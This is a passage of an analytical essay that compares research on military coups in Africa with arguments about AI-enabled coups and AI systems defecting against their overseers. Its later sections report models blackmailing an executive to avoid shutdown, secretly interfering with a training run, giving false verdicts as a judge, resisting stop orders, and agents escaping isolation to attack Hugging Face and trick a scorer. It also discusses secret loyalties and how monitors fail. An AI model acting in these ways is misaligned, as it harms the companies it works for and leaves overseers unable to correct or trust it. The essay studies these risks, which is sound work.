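Chad was the clearest exception. Soumahoro writes that the African Union has suspended every other country that has had a coup since 2003, and that it excused Chad on security grounds. Chad's army was a major partner in the region's war against jihadists. But Chad wasn't the first army to escape punishment. When Zimbabwe's army removed Robert Mugabe in 2017, other governments hardly reacted, as the political scientists Salah Ben Hammou and Jonathan Powell point out in allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?*

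American practice was also uneven well before 2020. The Congressional Research Service gives seven examples of events where US officials didn't formally apply Section 7008, six of them between 2009 and 2019. In Honduras in 2009, the State Department called the army's removal of the president a coup but not a "military coup". In Egypt in 2013, it never decided whether there had been a coup. Since 2020 officials have applied the law to Mali, Guinea, Myanmar, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon, though according to Lawfare they avoided the word "coup" for some time in Niger's case. So it's hard to blame the recent coups on a sudden failure to enforce the rules.

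West African sanctions had become harsher. The penalties listed in the ECOWAS protocol stop at suspension, but in January 2022 the bloc closed its members' borders with Mali and froze Malian state assets because the junta planned to stay in power for years. It lifted these measures in July, after the junta promised an election, which it later postponed. The commitment problem arose again because ECOWAS gave up its leverage in return for a promise that the junta could then break.

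Broad sanctions also hurt people who had no part in the coup, which the Lomé Declaration had warned against. Soumahoro thinks the damage to livelihoods turned many people against ECOWAS and helped the juntas present themselves as defenders of the nation. Some neighbouring states strengthened their ties with Mali's rulers, so the sanctions did not isolate the junta.

In January 2025 Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left ECOWAS. Suspension is a strong penalty only for governments that want to be members, and these three had formed their own alliance. Their departure reduced ECOWAS's power over them, and may also have made the bloc more cautious towards the remaining military governments, which could threaten to leave too.

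Enforcement of conditions after a coup seems to have weakened most. Déby and Oligui both won elections that the charter should have barred them from contesting. In Guinea, Doumbouya had promised to hand over to a civilian government, but DW's *How Africa can halt the 'new wave' of coups* (2025) reported that he was standing in the December 2025 election. The United States ended its restrictions on Gabon after Oligui's election because the law requires only that an elected government take office, even if the coup leader heads it. *Patterns of African Union Sanctions on Coups d'État* (2025) argues that the African Union's decisions follow its members' political interests and the principle of civilian control. A general can formally satisfy that principle by resigning his commission and winning an election.

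Coup leaders now also stay in power longer. ICIR's *Coups in west Africa have four things in common* puts the average in the current wave at nearly 1,000 days, compared with 22 before it. The earlier figure seems to be the median that Yekple and Mitkov report, and a few long-lived juntas can raise an average without changing the median. Several of the recent leaders are still in power, so their final totals will be higher. The increase is too large for these problems to explain, but the ratio of almost 50 to one isn't reliable.

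The air strikes in Benin were a different kind of outside pressure because they lowered the plotters' chance of success, not the value of winning. The Council on Foreign Relations concludes that reversing a coup often requires quick action and depends on how much support and control the original leader retains. Talon still had both, while Niger's Bazoum was a prisoner. That made intervening in Benin much easier, so it doesn't show that ECOWAS's members had become more determined since 2023.

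### Whether other patrons made the difference

A junta can ignore sanctions more easily if another government will replace the aid and protection it loses. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that the United States has less influence after coups because juntas can turn to China and Russia instead. This fits the Sahel, where all three juntas turned to Russia. It also fits the Cold War, when rival superpowers supported friendly military governments, and the decline in coups after that competition ended.

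Russian forces reached Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger after soldiers had already taken power there. Their arrival can help explain why the juntas stayed in power, but it can explain the coups only if the plotters expected such help. That is more plausible for Niger in 2023 than for Mali in 2020, because by 2023 officers could see that Mali's junta had found a new protector. Gabon's ruler didn't need a new protector. In 2024 the United States used its national security waiver under Section 7008 for the first time, to give his government maritime security assistance. Competition between patrons can weaken a penalty even when no coup government switches patrons, because each patron worries that a rival will replace it.

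### Whether one coup encourages another abroad

*Are Coups Really Contagious?* (Miller, Joseph and Ohl, 2018) found little evidence that a coup in one country makes coups in others more likely. If plotters learn from foreign coups, each lightly punished coup should have that effect. Coups can cluster because similar countries are near each other or because one shock hits several countries at once, and Miller and his colleagues argue that earlier research couldn't distinguish either cause from imitation. They ran nearly 1.2 million models with different time lags, controls and routes of influence, including trade. In these tests, protests and other mass events spread between countries, but coups didn't.

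The recent African coups have reopened the question of whether coups spread from country to country. In *The Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh argued that countries already prone to coups had simply had them in the same period, though he thought the norms against coups had eroded. Ben Hammou and Powell disagree, arguing that statistical tests usually look for imitation within one to three years, while plotters may wait much longer for a good opportunity. Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious?* describes how Egypt's Free Officers took power in 1952 and their imitators succeeded in Iraq six years later, in Yemen after ten years and in Libya after 17. Rulers were also watching, and Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered similar plots. Plots that fail in secret don't appear in the data as contagion.

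This is a fair criticism of short time windows, but longer ones make the theory very hard to refute. Arab states had 55 coup attempts between 1949 and 1980 by Quinlivan's count, so a 17-year window would contain about 29 of them on average. Almost every coup would then have an earlier one that its plotters could have copied. The Free Officers are a convincing example mainly because their imitators copied their name and programme. Similar evidence for the African coups would have to come from what plotters said to each other beforehand.

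Sanctioning one junta to deter coups elsewhere works only if officers abroad are paying attention. If Miller and colleagues are right that officers mostly watch events at home, punishing Niger's junta would do little to restrain officers in Benin. A rule that officers knew would apply to them could still deter them.

### What people say they would accept

Afrobarometer, which surveys public opinion across Africa, gave people in 39 countries a choice between two statements in its 2021–23 round. One was that the "armed forces should never intervene in the country's political process". The other was that the armed forces may legitimately take control of the government "when elected leaders abuse power for their own ends". Yekple and Mitkov set the answers beside those to other questions:

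| Position | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Prefer democracy to any other system | 66% |
| Reject military rule | 66% |
| Accept a takeover if elected leaders abuse their power | 54% |
| Accept such a takeover, aged 18 to 25 | 58% |
| Accept such a takeover, among those who reject military rule | 56% |

If 56% of the 66% who reject military rule would accept a takeover, about 37% of all respondents hold both views. The two views don't necessarily conflict. Answers to a newer question, which Yekple and Mitkov analysed for 22 countries in the 2024–25 round, suggest that most people who would accept a takeover want the soldiers to remove bad leaders and then hand power to an elected government.

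The wording probably raises support. It asks people to suppose that leaders are abusing their power, and offers no third option such as a court or an election. Someone who agrees with the statement in general might still oppose a coup against the current president. People living under a junta may also hesitate to say that soldiers should never intervene.

We also can't tell from this question whether acceptance rose before the coups, because Afrobarometer first asked it after they had begun. An older question about army rule shows support in Benin rising from below 11% in the survey wave that ended in 2013 to 19% by 2021 and about a third in the latest figures that allAfrica published. The increase was larger after 2021 than before, so the coups in neighbouring countries may have changed some people's minds. The order is clearer in Madagascar, where more than 60% of people said in 2024 that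 the armed forces could remove leaders who abused their power, a year before the coup there.

Public approval can encourage a coup by making officers expect little resistance. But it didn't save the plotters in Benin, and it doesn't restrain soldiers once they hold power. Yekple and Mitkov cite research by Marianne Dahl and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch which found that coups are more likely to lead to democracy when mass mobilisation accompanies them, because the mobilisation puts pressure on the new rulers. Mali had months of mass protest before its 2020 coup, but its junta later banned opposition protests, so people who help to bring down a president may not be able to gather again to remove the soldiers.

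The African Union may have made the public more tolerant of coups by enforcing only part of its charter. Soumahoro lists constitutional changes that extended presidents' time in office in Ivory Coast, Guinea, Gabon, Rwanda and the Central African Republic, and the union said nothing about any of them. Yekple and Mitkov want regional bodies to punish such changes as they punish coups. This would weaken a justification that Guinea's soldiers could use against Condé, but presidents would have to vote for sanctions that they might one day face themselves.

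## Arguments that carry the coup evidence over to advanced AI

Sanctions, public anger and the fear of splitting the army restrain coups by influencing people whose help the plotters need. Writers on AI have used coups to make two arguments about what could happen if machines did more of those people's work. The first compares AI systems to an army that might turn on its human superiors. The second compares them to an army that never refuses an order, so a president, general or company head could seize power almost without human supporters. Making AI systems more obedient would reduce the first risk but make them more useful to someone trying to seize power.

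### An army that never refuses

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the second argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, which is far beyond what was available when they wrote. Such systems would create three dangers:

- **Singular loyalty.** AI systems that replace soldiers or officials openly obey one leader.
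- **Secret loyalty.** AI systems seem to serve an institution but work for somebody else, as a spy does. A company head could have AI systems build this loyalty into their successors, which might later design or control military equipment.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control capabilities that nobody else has. They might hack into the army's robots, or secretly build their own drones in automated factories.

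In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening the country. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but don't specify which takes priority. The robots then obey some illegal orders, including ones that could enable a coup.

Davidson bases part of his case on Singh's coordination game. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he says a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10% of the machines if the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. In Ghana in 1967, Lieutenant Arthur's 120 men benefited from similar hesitation until loyal officers confronted them.

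Davidson also thinks AI could remove a weakness that Finer saw in military rule, its dependence on civilians to run the country. He mentions a Ghanaian junta that gave up power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it. A ruler with sufficiently capable AI could replace people who refused to cooperate.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that automating security forces would be dangerous even if nobody planned a coup, because it would weaken two checks that keep a government tied to its population. A government that mistreats its forces, or the people they come from, risks having them overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders.

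The teaching model, which Kulveit and colleagues don't use, shows how large this change would be. A ruler wouldn't need to give pay rises, promotions or influence over policy to an army that always obeyed, so the army would have no bargaining power to use on anyone's behalf. Such an army would be the most complete form of coup-proofing, and would protect a tyrant just as well as it would an elected president.

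### Whether a ruler would need new methods

One objection is that this argument pays too much attention to drone armies and too little to the power that leaders already have. An American president or a Chinese general secretary already commands the security forces. Officials tend to obey orders of doubtful legality in an emergency, and courts and legislatures may take months to respond. A leader who moves in small, ambiguous steps doesn't need active help from most people, only their inaction. On this view, a company or a rogue AI system that wanted power would do better to win over the president than to build its own army. (Supporters of this view also cite Chile, a stable democracy until 1973, as a warning against assuming that such countries are safe.)

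Davidson partly agrees. In the AXRP interview, he says a president who had made the military's robots loyal to himself wouldn't need brilliant strategic advice, because the next steps would be obvious. He also thinks such an army would violate the clear intent of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that a literal reading would forbid it.

The objection is convincing about who is best placed to take control of AI systems, but those systems still matter. Yoon in South Korea and Bolsonaro in Brazil already held the highest office but still needed their officers' help. Machines that always obeyed the president might have let them succeed. Automation would matter less to leaders who remove the checks on their power gradually and without soldiers. Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary as examples.

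### Machines that refuse illegitimate orders

Developers could try to preserve the human check by training AI systems to refuse such orders. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article on the California Law Review's website, quotes a passage from the constitution comparing Claude to a soldier who "might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters". Anthropic tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

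Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct it, but adds that this doesn't mean "blind obedience". The two instructions are compatible if Claude declines to help with a coup but doesn't resist when the appropriate people tell it to stop. Similarly, soldiers can refuse an order, as Korean soldiers did in December 2024, without claiming a veto.

Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and acknowledges that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. The systems most useful in a coup might well be specialised. A critic in Lawfare argues that a political constitution limits rulers to protect the people they rule, which this document doesn't set out to do. Anthropic can also revise the document, and a company head planning a coup could train a different model without it. Forethought therefore recommends independent audits for secret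 loyalties, and security measures that even senior executives can't bypass.

Refusal might also fail to stop a coup, if Davidson is right that a loyal 10% could seize power while the rest did nothing. The presidential guard in Benin fought back against a coup attempt in 2025, but machines that did the same would have to decide for themselves which side was legitimate. Armies that claim the right to decide this have often used it to take power. Forethought suggests a step between refusal and resistance, in which an AI system alerts several independent people when asked to help with a coup.

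Any such system also needs a way to interpret unclear laws. Forethought considers three, and each has a serious problem:

- The system could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but those authors might have intentions that nobody else knows about.
- It could follow the rulings of a committee, but the committee could then stage a coup.
- It could interpret the text itself, but it might act on a loophole that nobody had anticipated.

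A system trained to follow the constitution would have had a fairly clear answer in South Korea once the Assembly had voted. In Brazil in 2022, it would have had to interpret Article 142 before the Supreme Court ruled on the article's meaning.

Refusal training also assumes that training works. Forethought thinks a leader could take power using AI systems that only appeared loyal, and keep it for a while until the systems seized it themselves. Niger's Bazoum and Gabon's Bongo lost power to their own guards in much the same way.

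### Hanson and Kokotajlo on disloyal AI

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI systems turning on their owners would be a new kind of problem. In *Why not wait on AI risk?* (2022), he expects many competing suppliers to sell systems of similar ability that improve gradually. If a taxi firm's scheduling system stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

Hanson accepts that an AI system running an army could do a lot of damage before its government cut off its supplies. But managers already sometimes stop answering to owners, and generals to governments, and he thinks the usual ways of dealing with this are mostly adequate. Rival armies and firms limit what each can do, and liability insurance can compensate bystanders. He also observed that no machine-learning system seemed remotely inclined to mount a coup, a claim that can now be checked against later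 tests and incidents.

The coup record only partly supports Hanson's argument. Most armies obey their governments in most years, but about half of the coup attempts since 1950 succeeded. A foreign army can deter a general from invading its country, but does little to stop him from overthrowing his own government. Liability has a similar weakness, because a court can't collect damages from someone who controls the courts. Hanson's argument therefore works better for a firm in a functioning state than for a force that could capture the state.

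Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI developments, rejects Hanson's assumption that AI systems will keep each other in check. He thinks that even systems no better than humans at coordinating would probably act together once they had a high chance of success. In his view, unless developers learn to give AI systems the right goals, the systems' goals will differ systematically from people's, and even systems that disagreed with each other would naturally treat humans as the outsiders.

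Kokotajlo's main precedent is colonial conquest, in which European powers divided up other continents even while fighting each other. He expects that AI systems will eventually coordinate better than people, for example by reading each other's source code. He grants that developers might be able to prevent such coordination by rewarding systems for betraying one another, but he doesn't think that will happen by default.

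The colonial comparison has weaknesses. European powers had their own governments and armies before they reached the places they conquered, whereas people build AI systems and put them to work. Kokotajlo agrees that this gives people a huge advantage, but only if they use it to align the systems or limit what the systems can do. Conquest also wasn't inevitable, since Siam kept its independence while Britain and France colonised its neighbours. So the disagreement depends mostly on how alike the AI systems' goals turn out to be and how much control their developers keep.

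### Comparing the conditions for defection

The coup research can help us assess this disagreement if we compare armies and AI systems one condition at a time. Unless attributed to a named author, the comparisons below are inferences from that research, not findings about AI.

| Condition | Nearest counterpart in AI | Likely effect on defection |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Goals that developers didn't intend | More likely, if such goals exist |
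| Opportunity | Heavy reliance on AI, especially in a crisis | More likely |
| Capability gap | What AI systems could do before people stopped them | More likely as systems improve |
| Coordination | Many copies of one model | Fewer small plots, but a greater risk that all defect |
| Value of obeying | What a system's goals gain from continued service | Less likely, unless it expects retraining |
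| Punishment | Shutdown or retraining | Uncertain |
| Rival forces | AI systems from other suppliers | Less likely, if the systems differ enough |

An AI system has no career or salary, so officers' usual grievances don't carry over directly. Its motives would come from training and might be ones no officer has had, so lists of past coup motives are a poor guide.

Developers can examine a model's internal workings, test it repeatedly and retrain it, while a government can rarely find out even what its officers think. This gives developers a large advantage, but it depends on knowing what to look for. Forethought warns that auditors may miss a secret loyalty if their own AI is weaker than the audited company's.

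Finer thought armies gained an opportunity to intervene when governments came to depend on them. Forethought expects military competition and emergencies to push governments into deploying AI before they have adequate safeguards, which would create the same kind of dependence. Most governments need an army, but they can still choose which tasks to give to AI. That choice will become harder if their rivals automate first.

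Almost every modern army has long been able to overpower its government, so when an army has obeyed for decades, something other than weakness must be restraining it. An AI system may obey only because a rebellion would fail. In the teaching model, what it takes to keep an agent obedient rises steeply with the chance that its rebellion would succeed. A weak system's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a much stronger one with the same goals would behave.

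People may be able to keep the gap small in ways no army would accept. For example, Forethought recommends that autonomous weapons have a remote off-switch under human control, which wouldn't depend on the AI system's judgement.

### What changes when the soldiers are copies

**Coordination.** Human plotters have to guess what other officers will do, but copies of one model may share the same dispositions. If two copies know they are copies and know they face the same situation, each can expect the other to make the same choice. Both could then join a coup without holding a secret meeting, which an intelligence service might detect, or relying on a broadcast to tell them what others were doing.

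The similarity between copies of a model could also prevent plots. An army with thousands of officers will nearly always include a few who want a coup, but if one copy of a model is reliably loyal, the others probably are too. Small conspiracies should therefore be rarer than in a human army, but a flaw in the model could affect the whole force at once.

Copies won't always act alike, because they receive different instructions and information. Developers can also put a copy through thousands of simulated crises before they deploy it, which no government can do with a colonel. But the results would be misleading if the model could recognise a simulation and behaved better in one.

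Developers can try to directly train a model to object to seizing power, which would raise *L*, the value of obeying, in the no-coup condition. But an obedient subordinate can look exactly like a loyal one, so developers would still have trouble telling which they had trained.

An AI system with goals that retraining would remove might have a reason to defect before its developers can retrain it, and their promise to leave those goals alone would be hard to believe. This commitment problem arises only if the system has goals for the future and knows what its developers plan. Anthropic asks Claude to accept correction even when it is confident in its own reasoning, so that Claude wouldn't see retraining as something to resist.

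When a ruler purges some officers, he frightens those who remain. Retraining avoids this danger because a developer can replace every copy of a model. This protection fails if AI systems train the replacements and pass on a secret loyalty, as in Forethought's scenario.

**Punishment.** Prison and execution deter officers who value their lives and freedom. Shutting down one copy of a model might not deter it if other copies could still pursue its goals. But a failed attempt by one copy could lead developers to retrain them all, which would be a much greater loss. Which of these losses matters to a model depends on whether its goals concern that particular copy or the wider world. Hanson's liability rules instead punish the owner, which encourages more careful supervision.

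**Rival forces.** Forethought recommends that armies buy AI systems from several suppliers, and that those suppliers use models from different AI projects. It also suggests having AI systems from different projects monitor one another. This is a form of counterbalancing, and it works only if the systems don't fail together.

Suppose three AI systems guard a government, each has a 10% chance of siding with a coup, and the coup needs all three. The chance that all three side with it is 0.1% if they act independently, but 10% if they are copies that always act alike, in which case the second and third systems add no protection. If these two cases are equally likely, the chance is about 5%. Using different suppliers would help less than it seems to if the suppliers trained their models in similar ways.

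An AI guard might also lack the personal stake in its government's survival that leads human guards to resist coups. Developers could try to train it to defend the government anyway, but its loyalty would then depend on the same training methods whose failure it was meant to guard against.

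## What experiments and incidents with AI systems show so far

Hanson observed in 2022 that no AI system seemed inclined to displace a government, and none has tried since. But several have worked against the people running them, mostly in simulations, and in July 2026 on the computers of real companies. This evidence covers three of the conditions for defection: motive, coordination and the capability gap.

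### Models that faced replacement

In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email. Aengus Lynch and other researchers placed each model in a fictional company and let it read the staff's messages. In some runs the model faced replacement, in some the company's plans conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions, and in others both or neither applied. Either pressure alone could lead a model to act against the company. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later study of AI agents, describes models acting against the company "when faced with competing goals or replacement".

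In the best-known scenario, emails revealed that an executive was having an affair. The model could try to stop its own shutdown by threatening to expose the affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

The obvious objection is that the scenario was contrived. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the models turned to blackmail when they had no other way to achieve their goal. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI "scheming" with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes language, and argues that both relied too much on anecdotes and invited motivated reasoning. The 96% rate is more than an anecdote, but it comes from one situation that researchers built to produce a conflict. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic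 General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real use. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence points towards it but has serious limitations.

Anthropic's follow-up partly supports the objection. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat conversations without tools. They think that, in an unfamiliar setting, the model treated its instructions as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters in fiction often do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

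This explanation makes the behaviour seem less like a wish to survive, but it may be no less dangerous, because an agent with a real email account would send real threats even if it were only acting out a story. In a similar case outside the laboratory, a volunteer who maintained a software library rejected an autonomous agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

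### Whether replacement works like a threat to corporate interest

Officers defend the military's institutional interests as members of an organisation that will outlast them. A model facing shutdown is more like a single officer about to lose his command, except that it has no career to lose. In these tests, much of what it stood to lose was the chance to pursue a goal the researchers had written for it.

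Experiments on newer models come closer to corporate interest. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to help a simulated AI company with a training run that would supposedly remove another model's ability to say that it withdrew its consent. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 trials and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly in one of 20 trials, and the other ten models never did in 200 trials combined. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 trials, but told the team.

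The motive was again partly scripted, because the fictional message history already contained objections attributed to the model. The researchers had also developed the scenario by testing it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results don't rank the models fairly.

In another experiment, models judged whether a different model had followed its instructions. The correct answer was always no, because that model had refused to help with mass surveillance or with experiments meant to distress AI systems. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the judges, gave the false answer in 74% of cases when it learned that a truthful answer would help train such refusals out of future models, and in 3% of cases when a false answer would have that effect.

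In some of its written reasoning, Opus 4.8 referred to "training future versions of me", which resembles officers defending control over who joins the officer corps. Elsewhere it objected only that future models would help with harmful requests, which resembles soldiers refusing an order on principle. The experiment can't separate the two motives. A better test would use a label that protected future models' independence but affected no one else.

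The result also matters for rival guards. If an AI agent sabotages its work and the AI system checking it shares its objection, the checker may hide the sabotage without the two communicating. GPT-5.5 gave the false answer in 11% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 1%, which somewhat supports using models from different suppliers. But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were especially likely to defend.

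### Better scores and nothing to win

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, a shorter account of the follow-up, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has used blackmail in the original test. The training methods are relevant to the debate over whether foreign courses can teach officers restraint. In one set of experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, training on examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of harmful actions only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised people facing ethical dilemmas, worked about as well.

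A model can do well on a safety test and still behave badly in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on situations much like the blackmail test, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal signals it used to recognise a test.

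A more basic limit on all these tests is that success brings the model nothing that lasts. A model that behaves well in a simulation may do so because it objects to seizing power or because it has nothing to gain. Bad behaviour is somewhat more informative, but only if the model took the situation seriously, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

### Orders to stop

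Shutdown tests measure only whether a model stops when told to. In a 2025 test described in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, but in only 7 of 100 when it was instructed to allow the shutdown.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models by inserting an order to stop into records of half-finished work. In the main test, models could check whether the order came from their operator. In two further tests they could not, and one of these hid the order in a file or query result that the model read during its task, where an outsider might have planted it. The table shows results for one set of programming tasks.

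| Model | Didn't comply with an order it could check | Didn't comply with an order it couldn't check | Obeyed a planted order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

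When models could not check the source of an order, those that stopped most readily for their operator were generally also the easiest for an outsider to stop. Armies have the same weakness when a general joins a coup. Nearly all the models disobeyed less when they were able to check the source.

Some disobedience remained. In tests based on real programmers' conversations, the model had already confirmed that the order was genuine in 61% of the failures to comply. When models gave reasons, they often cited doubts about the order or the goal of finishing the task. That looks more like excessive focus on the task than self-preservation, although the stated reasons may not be the real causes.

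### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case of AI agents acting together began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work in isolation. Some of them found a way to exchange messages and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both published on 26 August, describe the incident. METR evaluates AI systems, and its investigators worked with one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

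METR found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. Many had received impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

The agents divided the work, with some looking for weaknesses, some searching for passwords and others coordinating. One agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. The agents also developed signals for pausing or vetoing an action. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own task to get information for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, or that already believed they had failed. Coup plotters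 who expect to lose their posts anyway are similarly willing to take risks.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. Most had already cheated to get the answers, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had found them. It didn't, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

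These accounts contain no evidence that the agents wanted to take power from OpenAI. The incident was closer to a mutiny than to a coup, though even that comparison is imperfect, because mutineers reject their orders, while these agents went far beyond what their orders allowed in pursuit of a high score.

The way agents joined looks more like a coup. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. A message board lets each agent see what many others are doing, much as a radio broadcast does for officers in Singh's coordination game. But judging by their written reasoning, the agents joined because the attack might help everyone cheat and because they were inclined to help their "peers", not because they feared ending up on the losing side, as Singh's officers do.

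One agent hesitated because it had no permission to harm a real company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A coup broadcast can likewise make an order look legitimate when nobody with authority has given it. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Nearly all the activity came from a single internal model, with GPT-5.6 Sol responsible for about 5%. If the agents that refused were copies of that internal model, then copies of the same model can choose differently even in similar situations.

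These findings warrant some caution because the investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI systems they described as often unreliable. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded the question that matters most for predicting defection, which is whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

### How large the capability gap is

The UK's AI Security Institute reported in 2026 that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete on their own was doubling every few months. The doubling had sped up, and recent models had exceeded the earlier trend. These tests measured individual models. METR thinks the agents in July reached some goals that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Organisation made the agents stronger, as it does armies, so tests of single models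 may understate what hundreds could do together.

AI systems still depend on people to keep them running, whereas an army continues to exist when its government orders it to stand down. In tests from the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that the five best models were better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to those machines. Those results are about a year old, but the July incident shows the same dependence. Activity against Hugging Face fell sharply on 12 July after many of the agents' runs ended, including those of the main coordinators METR identified. Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents the next day, and OpenAI later locked away the internal model.

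The gap also depends on how quickly people notice. After losing access to Hugging Face, the agents turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a research cluster. A security alert exposed them on 19 July, 11 days after they set up the message board. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using an earlier board in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July didn't understand what it meant.

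OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It had not applied that kind of monitoring to these tests. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI checked it after improving the monitoring with knowledge of what the agents had done. A more convincing test would measure how long people take to notice and stop a group of agents whose methods they haven't seen before.
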